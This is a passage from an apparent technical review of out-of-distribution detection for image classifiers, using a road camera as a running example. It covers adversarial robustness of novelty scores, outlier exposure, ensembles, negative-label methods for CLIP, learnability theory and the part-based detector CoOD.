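An attacker who doesn't know which images are familiar and which are novel has to apply the same kind of change to every image. In this case, trying to make familiar images look novel damaged the ranking more than trying to make novel images look familiar. The second approach raised the scores of familiar and novel images together, so much of their order stayed the same.

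The attacker with this knowledge can alter only one group. The result was then the reverse, with missed novelty easier to cause:

| Informed attack | AUROC after false novelty attack | AUROC after missed novelty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Stronger | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The stronger attacks reversed the ranking almost completely.

How well an attacker does without knowing which images are novel depends on the measure, because AUROC ignores the threshold. The changes that raised scores pushed the median novel image above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so an ordinary threshold would accept at least half of the altered novel images, whatever happened to the familiar ones. The changes that lowered scores could not push the median familiar image below the 1st percentile. At a fixed threshold, this attacker may therefore find it easier to make the system accept novel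 images than reject familiar ones.

The study covers one dataset and one network design, and Enevoldsen and colleagues say that other scores, including MSP, still need testing. The newer *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) supports the general concern with tests of 14 networks on images altered to make the classifier choose a wrong label. MSP's AUROC for separating original from altered images was 0.370 with the smallest changes and 0.023 with the largest, because the networks became very confident in the wrong class.

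Checking whether the network's decision stays the same under further slight changes did much better, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.73 in the same two cases. Measuring how far the features move under those changes did better still, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94. But the attacks were not designed to defeat either check, and the paper does not claim that the checks would withstand attacks that were.

Defences can also protect against one kind of error but not the other. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found this weakness in earlier detectors that alter the image before scoring it, such as ODIN. Their own method scores several noisy copies of each image and takes the median. If the median is above the lowest 5% of medians for familiar images, the image gets a bonus, which is larger when the copies' scores agree closely.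 In tests that included attacks to raise scores and attacks to lower them, this improved AUROC under attack by up to 40 points over earlier methods. The choice of how much noise to add involves a trade-off between performance on altered images and on unaltered ones.

Training a classifier to resist altered images does not automatically protect its novelty detector. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example that has two familiar classes and two regions of novel data. A perfect solution exists, but the paper argues that a network needs to train on altered examples of both familiar and novel data to become resistant. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier studies for flagging every altered image as novel, because an altered picture of a familiar object then sets off an unnecessary alarm.

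## Improving the score with more data, outliers and larger models

If a network accepts novel objects because its training let it discard the features that distinguish them from familiar ones, the obvious fix is to train it to keep those features. A single familiarity score per input may then be enough, and the rest of the system can stay as it is. This is the strongest argument for relying on the score, and several such fixes work in some conditions.

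### Training on more classes

Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 CIFAR-100 classes at random as familiar and 10 others as novel. They trained one network on the familiar classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80, which they call auxiliary classes. Both networks scored an image by its maximum logit over the 10 familiar classes, so the auxiliary classes could help only by changing the features the network learned. Adding them raised the average AUROC over five repetitions from 0.757 to 0.886. If the familiar and novel scores followed normal curves of equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images would miss about 48% of the novel ones instead of 75%.

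The features also became more specialised. With 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of familiar images, while with 90 classes many more features were active on only a few images. Similarly, a road camera that also learned to recognise dogs and pushchairs would need features for fur and hoods.

The second network trained on nine times as many images, so part of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. The auxiliary classes came from the same collection as the novel ones and probably included some similar to them. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, so a half-hidden cyclist could look novel. The Mahalanobis score improved little with auxiliary training, reaching only 0.588.

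### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network's confidence directly. During training, the network also receives outliers, which are images from outside the familiar classes, and learns to give every class the same probability for them. Training minimises

L = E_familiar[−log p_y(x)] + α · E_outlier[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

where E is an average over images of each kind, p_k is the softmax probability of class k, y is the correct label, K is the number of classes and α sets how much the outliers count. If the horse were an outlier, its probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84% would give a value of 1.84 inside the second average. Training would push this towards its minimum, log 3 or 1.10, where all three probabilities are equal.

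Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and α = 0.5. Detection improved on most of the six collections of novel images, but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

The network's classification accuracy also fell on ordinary familiar images, and by over 10% on covariate-shifted ones, which included pictures with added noise, blur and fog. This is probably because the loss trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual pictures, and a foggy picture of a familiar object is also unusual. The test covers one small network and one set of outliers, and a smaller α might reduce accuracy less. But the road camera would be less accurate on every foggy drive, and would benefit from better detection only when something novel appeared.

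Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural solution because it gives the network an output for novelty. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as novel, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

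Using only two outlier classes makes this a harsh test, and a more varied set would cover more, but the road camera's difficult cases are like the hamster. An unseen class made up of mattresses and traffic cones would probably catch a fallen suitcase, but a horse might still be closer to the cyclists than to that class.

### Ensembles and uncertainty about the weights

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. Bayesian methods similarly replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over possible sets. Both reveal how much the predictions vary between plausible versions of the network. If H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, then

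H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ)

The mutual information I(Y; Θ) between the label Y and the weights Θ measures how much the versions disagree, and the other term on the right measures how uncertain each version is.

Suppose two networks both give the boxy off-road car a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a truck. The total entropy is 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one network is instead 90% sure that an object is a car and the other is 90% sure that it is a truck, the total entropy is still 0.69 and the MSP of the average prediction is still 0.50, but 0.37 of the entropy comes from disagreement. Measuring disagreement could prevent the false alarms that arise when an object fits two familiar labels.

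Li and colleagues object that familiar data alone can remove this disagreement. With unlimited familiar data, the distribution over weights would shrink to a single point and the disagreement would vanish for every input, including novel ones such as horses. They showed this with a Bayesian final layer on fixed ResNet-18 features, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the result for a single set of weights.

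The argument proves that uncertainty about the weights is not the same thing as novelty. It does not prove that this uncertainty is useless with finite data, as a simple linear model makes clear. With n training examples, noise of variance 1 and a prior of strength λ, the variance of the model's output for features h is

hᵀ(λI + nA)⁻¹h

where A is the average of hhᵀ over the training data. Take λ = 1 and a feature with an average square of 1. A unit of that feature contributes a variance of about 0.001 after 1,000 examples and 0.000001 after a million. A feature that is always zero in familiar data still contributes 1, however large n becomes. A novel object that activated it would stand out more and more clearly.

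Even when the variance shrinks for all inputs, their ranking can stay the same, and AUROC depends only on ranking. AUROC can fall, however, when a score combines disagreement with uncertainty that does not shrink, as MSP on the average prediction does. Li and colleagues used MSP in their illustration, so that choice may explain some of the decline.

With finite data, a more serious limit is that no distribution over the final weights can restore a feature the network never learned. For this reason, Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from ensembles unless the members learn different features. Separately trained networks may do so, but their training does not require it. An ensemble is therefore worth testing, but collecting more familiar data may not improve it.

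### Combining features and logits

A hybrid score helps if its parts fail on different images. Li and colleagues rescaled MSP and the Mahalanobis score and added them. On Textures, the sum beat both parts for some networks. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was no more consistent. If a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, both parts accept the dog, and so does their sum.

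*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical models that compare images with text, keeps more information before reducing it to one number. It records the image's similarity to the description of each familiar class at several layers of the network, adds 32 numbers that summarise the image features, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list from those of familiar images. Two images can have the same highest similarity but differ in the rest of the list, and MCM would largely compress those differences into one confidence value.

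On a set of tissue slides, the method reached an AUROC of 0.875 with one model, well ahead of confidence scores. With another model, it did worse than a Mahalanobis distance computed from image features alone. The novel slides differed from the familiar ones partly in how laboratories had acquired them, so the result does not show how well the method detects new classes alone. Islam and colleagues report that semantic shifts remain a challenge. The best number of layers also depended on the type of novelty. More layers helped with the slides, while fewer worked better for chest X-rays that showed unfamiliar findings.

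### Larger networks

Scale is a more promising fix because training on more kinds of image can supply the missing features. Li and colleagues found a large improvement at the top of the range. The table gives the FPR95 of maximum logit, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 70.8% | 48.0% |
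| ConvNeXt V2-L (larger) | 71.0% | 46.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Increasing ConvNeXt's size alone barely improved its score. DINOv2's advantage probably comes largely from its internet-scale training data, although its design and training method differ too. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, AUROC with MSP rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, the scores of similarly accurate networks varied more on ImageNet-OOD and the pretraining data mattered more, which is consistent with this explanation of DINOv2's advantage.

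Even so, ViT-G/14 did not completely separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues trained their oracle, the linear classifier that learns from both familiar and novel images, on this network's features, and its error was still over 5%, meaning an AUROC below 0.95. If the scores for familiar and novel images followed normal curves of equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would miss at least a quarter of the novel images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones.

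The best of six ordinary scores fell well short of the oracle. Using the novel images to select directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap, as it had with the smaller networks. Larger networks therefore keep more of the features that matter, but detecting novelty still requires picking them out from many that do not.

### Adding names for novel things

Vision-language models such as CLIP also benefit from web-scale training, and NegLabel tries to improve their scores with negative names from a dictionary. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) reports figures for ImageNet-1k that show how much the results depend on the kind of novelty. Benchmarks usually treat iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs, as distant from ImageNet, and NINCO as close to it.

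| Score | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, familiar names only | 32.2% | 41.0% | 79.3% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 28.6% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | 1.5% | 23.9% | 62.0% |

By these FPR95 values, negative names have nearly solved detection on iNaturalist, but the best of these methods still misses most of NINCO.

NegLabel's success on iNaturalist depends on the dictionary. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a list of common English words. NegLabel then accepted 65.4% of iNaturalist images, twice as many as MCM, which uses no negative names. On SUN, a collection of scene pictures, the share accepted rose only from 20.5% to 24.2%. Everyday vocabulary probably covers scenes well but contains few names of species. A larger CLIP model did not make up for missing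 words, as moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 lowered the average share NegLabel accepted over four novel datasets only from 25.4% to 24.8%.

Negative names seem to help when familiar objects change in appearance. Peng and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.767 for MCM and 0.945 for NegLabel when the familiar images were paintings, cartoons and other renditions. One reason may be that NegLabel adds up the similarities to all the familiar names, so doubt between two breeds of dog does not lower its score. The novel images in this test did not include NINCO, so the result does not show that NegLabel can separate a drawing of a familiar object from a close novelty. Liang and colleagues point out that methods with external vocabularies generally work only for semantic shift. A list of object names would not help to flag an image too foggy for its label to be trusted.

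The added names can also make familiar images look novel. In an example from Ansari and colleagues, a photograph of a daisy, a familiar class, has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative name "blue-eyed african daisy". At the usual temperature of 0.01, this difference of 0.029 gives the negative name 18 times the weight. An image of a beach, also a familiar class, matched "costa rica" better than "beach".

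*NegRefine* uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of familiar classes from the list. It also tests whether a familiar and a negative name describe the picture better together. In one picture, "bee" had a similarity of 0.302 and "tickseed sunflower" 0.319, while "bee and tickseed sunflower" had 0.344. The method compares the pair with the negative name alone:

S_pair = exp(0.344/0.01) / (exp(0.344/0.01) + exp(0.319/0.01)) = 0.92

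If adding "bee" had made no difference, the value would be 0.5. The method adds twice the highest such value to the NegLabel score. This suits ImageNet, where a picture counts as familiar if it contains a bee, whatever else it shows. For the road camera, the same rule could make the system miss a mattress, because "cyclist and mattress" would be a very good description of a crop containing both.

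To correct for overlapping names, Peng and colleagues assume that half the dictionary's words match some familiar class, estimate what those words contribute by slightly altering the familiar names' lists of numbers, and subtract that amount. This lowered the average share of novel images accepted from 25.4% to 22.4%. However, the average includes SUN, Places (another collection of scenes) and Textures. Ansari and colleagues report manual checks in which 26%, 60% and 26% of sampled images from these sets, respectively, belonged to ImageNet classes. A perfect detector would accept those images, so the three-point improvement is hard to interpret.

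Other methods generate names instead of taking them from a dictionary, but *ClusterMine* (2025) notes that generated names can also overlap with the familiar classes. *NegAS* (2026), which adds negative names to an object detector, generates candidates with a language model and keeps those least similar to the familiar classes, discarding closer ones such as "school bus" and "sofa". *Vision Also You Need* (2026) generates names with a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text. For distant novelty, it also selects the candidate least like the familiar category.

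This choice prevents overlap, but it removes the names needed to detect novel objects that resemble known classes. For the road camera, it would favour "teapot" over "motor scooter", although a scooter is much more likely to appear and to be mistaken for a cyclist.

### Novel to the task or to the network

The best ViT and ConvNeXt networks in the comparison by Li and colleagues had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the pictures in ImageNet-OOD were taken. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher than that of other networks, but their accuracy on familiar images was almost the same. The pictures counted as novel because they were outside the task's 1,000 labels, but the networks had already learned from them.

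This is useful to developers, because a camera system has to detect horses and pretraining on horses may be the best way to achieve that. But the result is little evidence of how the system would handle a type of vehicle invented next year, which would be missing from both the label list and the pretraining data.

"Novel" therefore still has a clear meaning relative to a task's labels. Showing that an object is novel to a network trained on web-scale data is much harder, because few outsiders can check everything in that data. When a vision-language detector uses the word "horse" to help separate a horse from a cyclist, it is doing something close to ordinary classification with a longer list of labels. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the detector would detect an object for which it has neither pictures nor a name.

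### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no amount of familiar data is enough to learn novelty detection. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference. In its theory, detection is learnable if an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples approaches the best achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and novel distributions that the assumptions allow.

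This is impossible without assumptions. If some pictures could be either familiar or novel, the best decision about them depends on how common novel pictures are, and familiar data contain no information about that.

Fang shows in the longer 2024 version that ruling out overlap is not enough. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take more than 10^7,000 forms, so the theorem is of little practical help.

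A more useful result applies when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one classifier can come as close as desired to the best result on the familiar data and on every allowed kind of novelty at once. Fang concludes that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach more hopeful results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples needed depend on the familiar distribution, instead of requiring one number that works for every such distribution.

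| Assumption | Learnable if the number may vary | Learnable with one fixed number |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group is smooth | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on size |
| They do not overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
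| The same, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, even with limited size |

The result for a known distance implies that any input within τ of a training example is familiar, so a simple detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. It uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of −τ.

However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If familiar inputs filled a cube with sides of length 1 and τ were 0.5, covering the cube would take at least 400 examples if inputs have 10 features and more than 10^69 if they have 100. Real images occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be why detectors work at all. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that real data may have favourable properties that the worst cases lack.

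The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. The network that gave dogs nearly the same features as cats left no gap there, so more pictures of cats would not have helped. Better pretraining can help by moving the groups apart.

Unlabelled inputs collected in use do not remove the difficulty. Since a run of low scores can come from novel objects or from familiar ones in new conditions, a method without labels must choose a threshold that is safe in both cases. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, it can guarantee to catch only a fraction

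κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the novel inputs that a detector with the right threshold would catch, where α is the permitted rate of false novelty and π is the share of inputs that are novel. With α at 5%, κ is 84% if 1% of inputs are novel, but only 21% if 20% are. The novel inputs in the paper's own tests were far from this worst case, and there a method without labels could do better than the guarantee.

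## Checking an object's parts and their arrangement

All the scores described so far are totals. The horse passes as a cyclist because enough of its features match those of a cyclist, and no step checks whether the picture contains wheels. Developers could add a structural check, which tests whether things fit together as they do in familiar data. For a cyclist, this would mean listing the expected parts, looking for each one, and testing whether they are in their usual places.

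### Parts in human vision

The idea comes from psychology. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people divide the image of an object at its deep inward corners and match each piece to one of about 36 simple solids, which he called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. People can tell geons apart by edge properties that look the same from most viewpoints, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

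The arrangement matters as well as the parts. A cylinder and a curved handle make a cup if the handle is on the side, or a pail if it is across the top. Biederman considered relations such as which of two geons is larger, which is on top and where they join, and counted 57.6 combinations (an average, because "on top" does not apply to every object). With 36 geons, this allows 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 75,000, objects made of two geons, and about 154 million made of three.

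By Biederman's generous estimate, people know about 30,000 objects, which would fill only 0.02% of the three-geon combinations. If known objects are spread fairly evenly among these combinations, changing one part or one relation will almost never turn one known object into another, and he found the same in informal trials. A novelty detector should therefore have a good chance of recognising almost any rearrangement of familiar parts as new, including the home-built vehicle with a truck's cab and a bicycle's wheels.

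Biederman also drew a nonsense object made of simple solids. People largely agreed on how to divide it into parts, although they knew it was unfamiliar, and could say that it looked a bit like a hot dog cart. A perception system that could do this could report to the planner an unknown object with two wheels and a cab, instead of only flagging the object as unknown.

His experiments suggest that people can recognize an object when many of its parts are missing. In one, 48 people named line drawings that they saw for a tenth of a second. Some of the objects needed six or nine parts to look complete, but people named almost 90% of them correctly from only three or four. However, the drawings kept the largest and most distinctive parts, which a parked van might hide. None of the experiments tested whether people use these 36 solids, and according to rival theories, people remember views of an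 object from particular angles.

The theory covers only objects with definite boundaries, so it leaves out water, sand and snow. It gives colour and texture a secondary role, and Biederman did not expect it to distinguish a wood thrush from a sparrow.

### Building a detector from parts

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the idea in a detector called CoOD. The detector uses the vision-language model CLIP without further training and replaces geons with parts that have everyday names.

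The first step is to list the parts of every familiar class. The researchers asked a language model, ChatGPT-4o, for four to six parts per class that are large, easy to see and useful for telling the class from similar ones. It listed a body, a handle, a rim and a base for both a bucket and a cup, so checking parts alone could not tell the two apart, as in Biederman's example.

The researchers call the list's error rate negligible, but the list contains some clear mistakes. ImageNet's "plane" is a carpenter's tool, but the list gives it a nose, wings, a fuselage and a tail. Its "pirate" is a ship, but the list gives it a hat, coat, sash and boot. In a test on 54 classes, the researchers told the language model to include at least one rare or false part for each class, and the share of novel images accepted rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This shows that the detector tolerates a poor list,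 but also suggests that its success does not depend much on having the right parts.

The second step is to find the parts in the picture. The software makes a heat map of the regions that best match the class name and zooms in on them. It then makes a heat map for each part name and assigns each region to the part that matches it best, or to the background if that matches better. To isolate a part, the software keeps it sharp and blurs everything else. It also gives CLIP an extra input averaged over the part's region, so that the surroundings influence the result less.

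The third step scores the parts. For a picture x and a class y with n_y parts, let x_yp be the picture with only part p left sharp. The score, which the researchers call the Component Shift Score, is

S_parts(x) = max_y P(y|x) · (1/n_y) Σ_p P(p|x_yp)

For each class, the formula multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability of its parts, then takes the highest result across classes. CLIP computes both probabilities by comparing pictures with names, as in maximum concept matching (MCM).

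Suppose the parts of a cyclist are wheels, handlebars, a helmet and legs, and CLIP gives the class "cyclist" a probability of 0.98 for each of these four pictures. The part probabilities are invented.

| Picture | Wheels | Handlebars | Helmet | Legs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in full view | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Cyclist behind a van | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
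| Horse with a rider | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |

The parts separate the horse from the cyclists, which the class probability alone cannot do. But they do not separate the ridden horse from the half-hidden cyclist, because a hidden wheel lowers the score as much as a missing one. Each part's score is also a similarity, with the same weaknesses as a similarity for the whole picture. For example, a horse's legs may match the word "legs" very well.

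The fourth step checks the arrangement of the parts. The software picks the four small patches that best represent each part and compares them with stored familiar pictures, a varied 1% of the training set. For each stored picture, it pairs the patches one to one to maximize their total similarity. It then finds the affine transform, a combination of shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting, that brings the patches as close as possible to their partners. It keeps the stored picture with the smallest average distance between paired patches after the transform.

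The Compositional Consistency Score is then

S_arrangement(x) = max_y (1/|K|) Σ_{(i,j) in K} exp(−‖M(e_i) − e_j‖²) · cos(z_i, z_j)

where K is the set of paired patches, e_i and e_j are the positions of a pair, M is the transform, and z_i and z_j are the features of the two patches. In words, it is the average similarity of the pairs, with less weight for pairs that remain far apart after the transform.

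Suppose four parts form a square in the new picture, but in the stored picture one of them is 4 units from its corner of the square. A least-squares fit spreads the mismatch evenly, leaving every part 1 unit from its counterpart. Each similarity is then multiplied by exp(−1), or about 0.37. With an exact fit, the factor would be 1.

The transform lets the detector ignore harmless differences, such as a cyclist being further away or on the other side of the picture. But it also cancels rotation. A truck lying on its side has its parts in the right places relative to each other, so it would fit a stored picture of an upright truck almost perfectly, and the planner would get no warning.

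An affine transform can also move any three points that are not in a line exactly onto any other three. For a class with only three listed parts, such as a dining table (top, legs and apron), it can therefore line up the parts' centres after any rearrangement. The only mismatch left is between patches within the same part.

The final score is S_parts + α · S_arrangement, with α set to 0.5 for most tests and 0.2 for birds, whose shapes differ little between species. The choice of α made little difference in one test, where values from 0.1 to 1 gave an FPR95 between 9.9% and 12.9%.

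CoOD still produces a single familiarity score and needs a threshold. Because the score is a sum, well-matched parts can make up for a poor arrangement. As the formulas are written, the two maxima can even come from different classes, so the home-built vehicle could get its parts score from the truck class and its arrangement score from the bicycle class.

### Why several parts can help

Suppose that each part passes its check with a probability of 0.9 in familiar objects and 0.5 in novel ones, and that the checks are independent. With one part, the detector accepts 90% of familiar objects and 50% of novel ones. With four parts, it could accept an object if at least three of them pass. A familiar object then passes with a probability of

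4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴ = 0.95

and a novel one with a probability of 4 × 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.31. Both error rates fall, which moving the threshold on a single score cannot achieve.

| Rule | Familiar objects accepted | Novel objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part, which must pass | 90% | 50% |
| 4 parts, at least 3 must pass | 95% | 31% |
| 5 parts, at least 3 must pass | 99% | 50% |
| 5 parts, at least 4 must pass | 92% | 19% |
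| 12 parts, at least 9 must pass | 97% | 7% |

Checking five parts instead of four while still requiring three passes raises the share of novel objects accepted from 31% to 50%, because each object has one more chance to reach three passes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, in general, adding a part lowers this share only if the required number of passes also rises.

The more important condition is that the checks are independent. If all the parts of an object pass or fail together, the three-of-four rule accepts 90% of familiar objects and 50% of novel ones, the same as checking one part. If this happens for half of all objects and the checks are independent for the rest, the rule accepts 92% of familiar objects and 41% of novel ones, losing about half of its improvement on novel objects.

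Checks on an object's parts can fail together for many reasons. Fog makes all the parts harder to recognise, and so does a small or distant view. When a network processes the whole picture, a convincing wheel can also affect how the network classifies the patch next to it. CoOD zooms in and blurs the surroundings to reduce this last kind of dependence because, in the researchers' approximation, positive correlation between parts generally raises the share of novel inputs accepted.

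Occlusion is another common cause. A cyclist with only a helmet and handlebars showing can pass at most two checks, so the three-of-four rule always rejects the cyclist. A more lenient rule could ignore the hidden parts and require both visible ones to pass, which would accept 81% of such cyclists and 25% of novel objects. But to use this rule, the software has to distinguish wheels hidden behind a van from missing wheels.

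### How much the parts contribute

The table gives FPR95 for CoOD and MCM, both using the same CLIP model, and for CoOD-F, a faster version of CoOD. CoOD-F keeps the part names but compares them with the whole picture instead of isolating each part, and it has no arrangement score.

| Novel images | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen bird species | 73.0% | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Four sets distant from ImageNet (average) | 37.6% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
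| ImageNet-OOD | 81.0% | 58.6% | 51.4% |
| NINCO | 79.6% | 75.6% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet classes with similar parts | 78.0% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | 95.5% | 58.0% | 46.4% |

The bird result is the most impressive because most of the novel species were close relatives of the familiar ones, which made up about half the species in each group of related birds. Every other detector in the comparison accepted at least 70% of the novel birds. With a larger CLIP model, CoOD accepted even fewer of them (18.7%), while MCM accepted slightly more (74.9%), so a larger model alone did not bring the same improvement.

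But CoOD-F, which never checks parts separately, keeps about four fifths of the improvement on birds. On the four distant sets, it did slightly better than the full method. Much of the benefit on these two tests therefore seems to come from adding more words to the comparison, not from checking parts.

A second test on the birds supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied the number of parts, using the dataset's own parts list.

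| Parts per bird | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 73.0% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21.3% |

Checking the first part gives nearly all of the improvement, and checking three more lowers FPR95 by only another 2.9 points. Twelve parts did worse than four, though they should do far better if the checks were independent, as in the calculation above. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's limited ability to represent very small parts.

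The paper's appendix lists the single part as "body", although its main text mentions the head as an example. The body is most of the bird, so checking it may be little more than looking again with the background removed.

CoOD's success with birds is also surprising for a method based on Biederman's theory. Related species have the same parts in the same places and differ mainly in colour and markings, which play a minor role in the theory. In one example, other detectors accepted a blue grosbeak as an indigo bunting, but CoOD flagged it because of the orange feathers on its wing. This is useful, but CoOD was checking appearance more closely, not checking structure.

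Language matters more for birds than for other objects. Replacing the part names with groups of similar-looking image regions raised FPR95 by 1.8 points on 54 ImageNet classes but by 9.5 points on birds. The researchers describe the results as only slightly worse and credit the use of parts more than language, which fits the ImageNet result better than the bird result.

The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because some images in the four distant test sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures) show ImageNet classes. In the samples that Ansari and colleagues checked by hand, an average of at least 28% of images did. If those samples are typical, a detector that accepts only 18.6% of the images must be flagging some familiar things as novel.

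CoOD still accepted about two thirds of the images in NINCO, which is a better test of difficult cases. NegRefine, which uses negative names instead of parts, accepted 62.0% in a separate test, where MCM scored almost the same as it did in this one. With names for novel things added, CoOD accepted 61.4%. For close novelty, parts and extra names seem to help by similar amounts, and combining them adds little.

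### Misplaced parts

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of parts, so the researchers made pictures that do. They asked an image generator for a surreal design prototype of a familiar object with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. For comparison, they generated familiar objects with the part in its normal place, using the same random seed. They removed pictures in which the part itself had changed or the object no longer made sense.

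MCM was close to guessing on these pictures, with an AUROC of 0.545, while CoOD reached 0.942. This is the strongest evidence that a check of arrangement can detect something a whole-picture score misses. But at the usual threshold, CoOD still accepted 46.4% of the misplaced parts. If the scores for familiar and altered pictures followed normal curves of equal spread, the same AUROC would give about 28%, so some familiar pictures probably had unusually low scores that lowered the threshold.

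MCM is also a weak baseline here. ViM, a hybrid score that uses no information about parts, had an AUROC of 0.763. It accepted 55.4% of the novel pictures, only nine percentage points more than CoOD at this threshold.

CoOD-F reached an AUROC of 0.811 without any arrangement score. If the two groups of pictures differed only in where the parts were, comparing part names with the whole picture should have worked poorly. Either CLIP's features already capture some of the arrangement, or the generator left other differences between the groups. A part in an impossible position might come with strange shadows or a blurred join. Testing detectors on real objects that someone has taken apart and reassembled would help settle this.

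The test on real photographs was less successful. The researchers grouped ImageNet classes that share similar parts (such as barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs, or tandems, tricycles, unicycles and mountain bikes). They treated each class in turn as familiar and the rest of its group as novel. CoOD's AUROC was 0.754, against 0.688 for MCM, but CoOD-F did worse than MCM.

The researchers acknowledge that these groups do not test arrangement alone. A unicycle, for example, differs from a mountain bike in the number of its wheels as well as their position. The photographs give CoOD these additional clues, yet it still accepted 66.7% of the novel classes. That figure is probably a better guide to how the road camera would handle the home-built vehicle than the figure from the generated pictures, although neither test contains anything quite like that vehicle.

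### Viewpoint, soft objects and speed

A structural check could also reduce false alarms, because a drawing of a bicycle still has wheels and handlebars. When only the familiar classes had changed in appearance, CoOD had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.663 for MCM. CoOD still accepted 58.1% of the novel images, while MCM accepted 80.0%.

Novel objects are harder to detect when the familiar ones are photographed from unusual viewpoints. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects at odd angles and in cluttered rooms. For 104 classes, CoOD accepted 10.0% of novel images as familiar when the familiar objects came from ImageNet and 23.9% when they came from ObjectNet. In the ObjectNet test, maximum logit accepted 26.0%, and ODIN had a slightly higher AUROC than CoOD (0.951 against 0.936).

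One likely reason is that an affine transform treats an object as if it were flat. It can rotate and stretch a side view of a bicycle, but it cannot produce the front view, where one wheel hides the other and the handlebars stick out on both sides. Storing more views might help, although storing ten times as many raised the AUROC by only 0.2 points in a test on ordinary photographs.

Adding names for novel things to CoOD cut the share of ObjectNet it accepted from 23.9% to 3.5%. However, a detector that used such names but no parts accepted only 4.0%.

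CoOD is not well suited to soft or shapeless objects. No single transform can match a bending body, so CoOD depends on having a stored picture in a similar pose. The researchers argue that anatomy limits how far an animal's parts can move, and the bird results support this. When an object has no clear parts, the language model lists very few, and CoOD becomes a detector for the whole object. For a tennis ball, the model lists only the surface, and for a bubble, only the film and the reflection.

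Speed is a more immediate problem for the road camera. On a powerful graphics card, MCM processed 89 images a second and CoOD about 1.5. CoOD would need almost seven seconds to check ten objects, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 90 metres. The researchers say they chose slower general-purpose tools to keep the comparison fair, and suggest using dedicated networks to find and match the parts. CoOD-F runs at 85 images a second, but it leaves out the arrangement check, which is the reason to use such a method for compositional novelty.

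### Patterns without names

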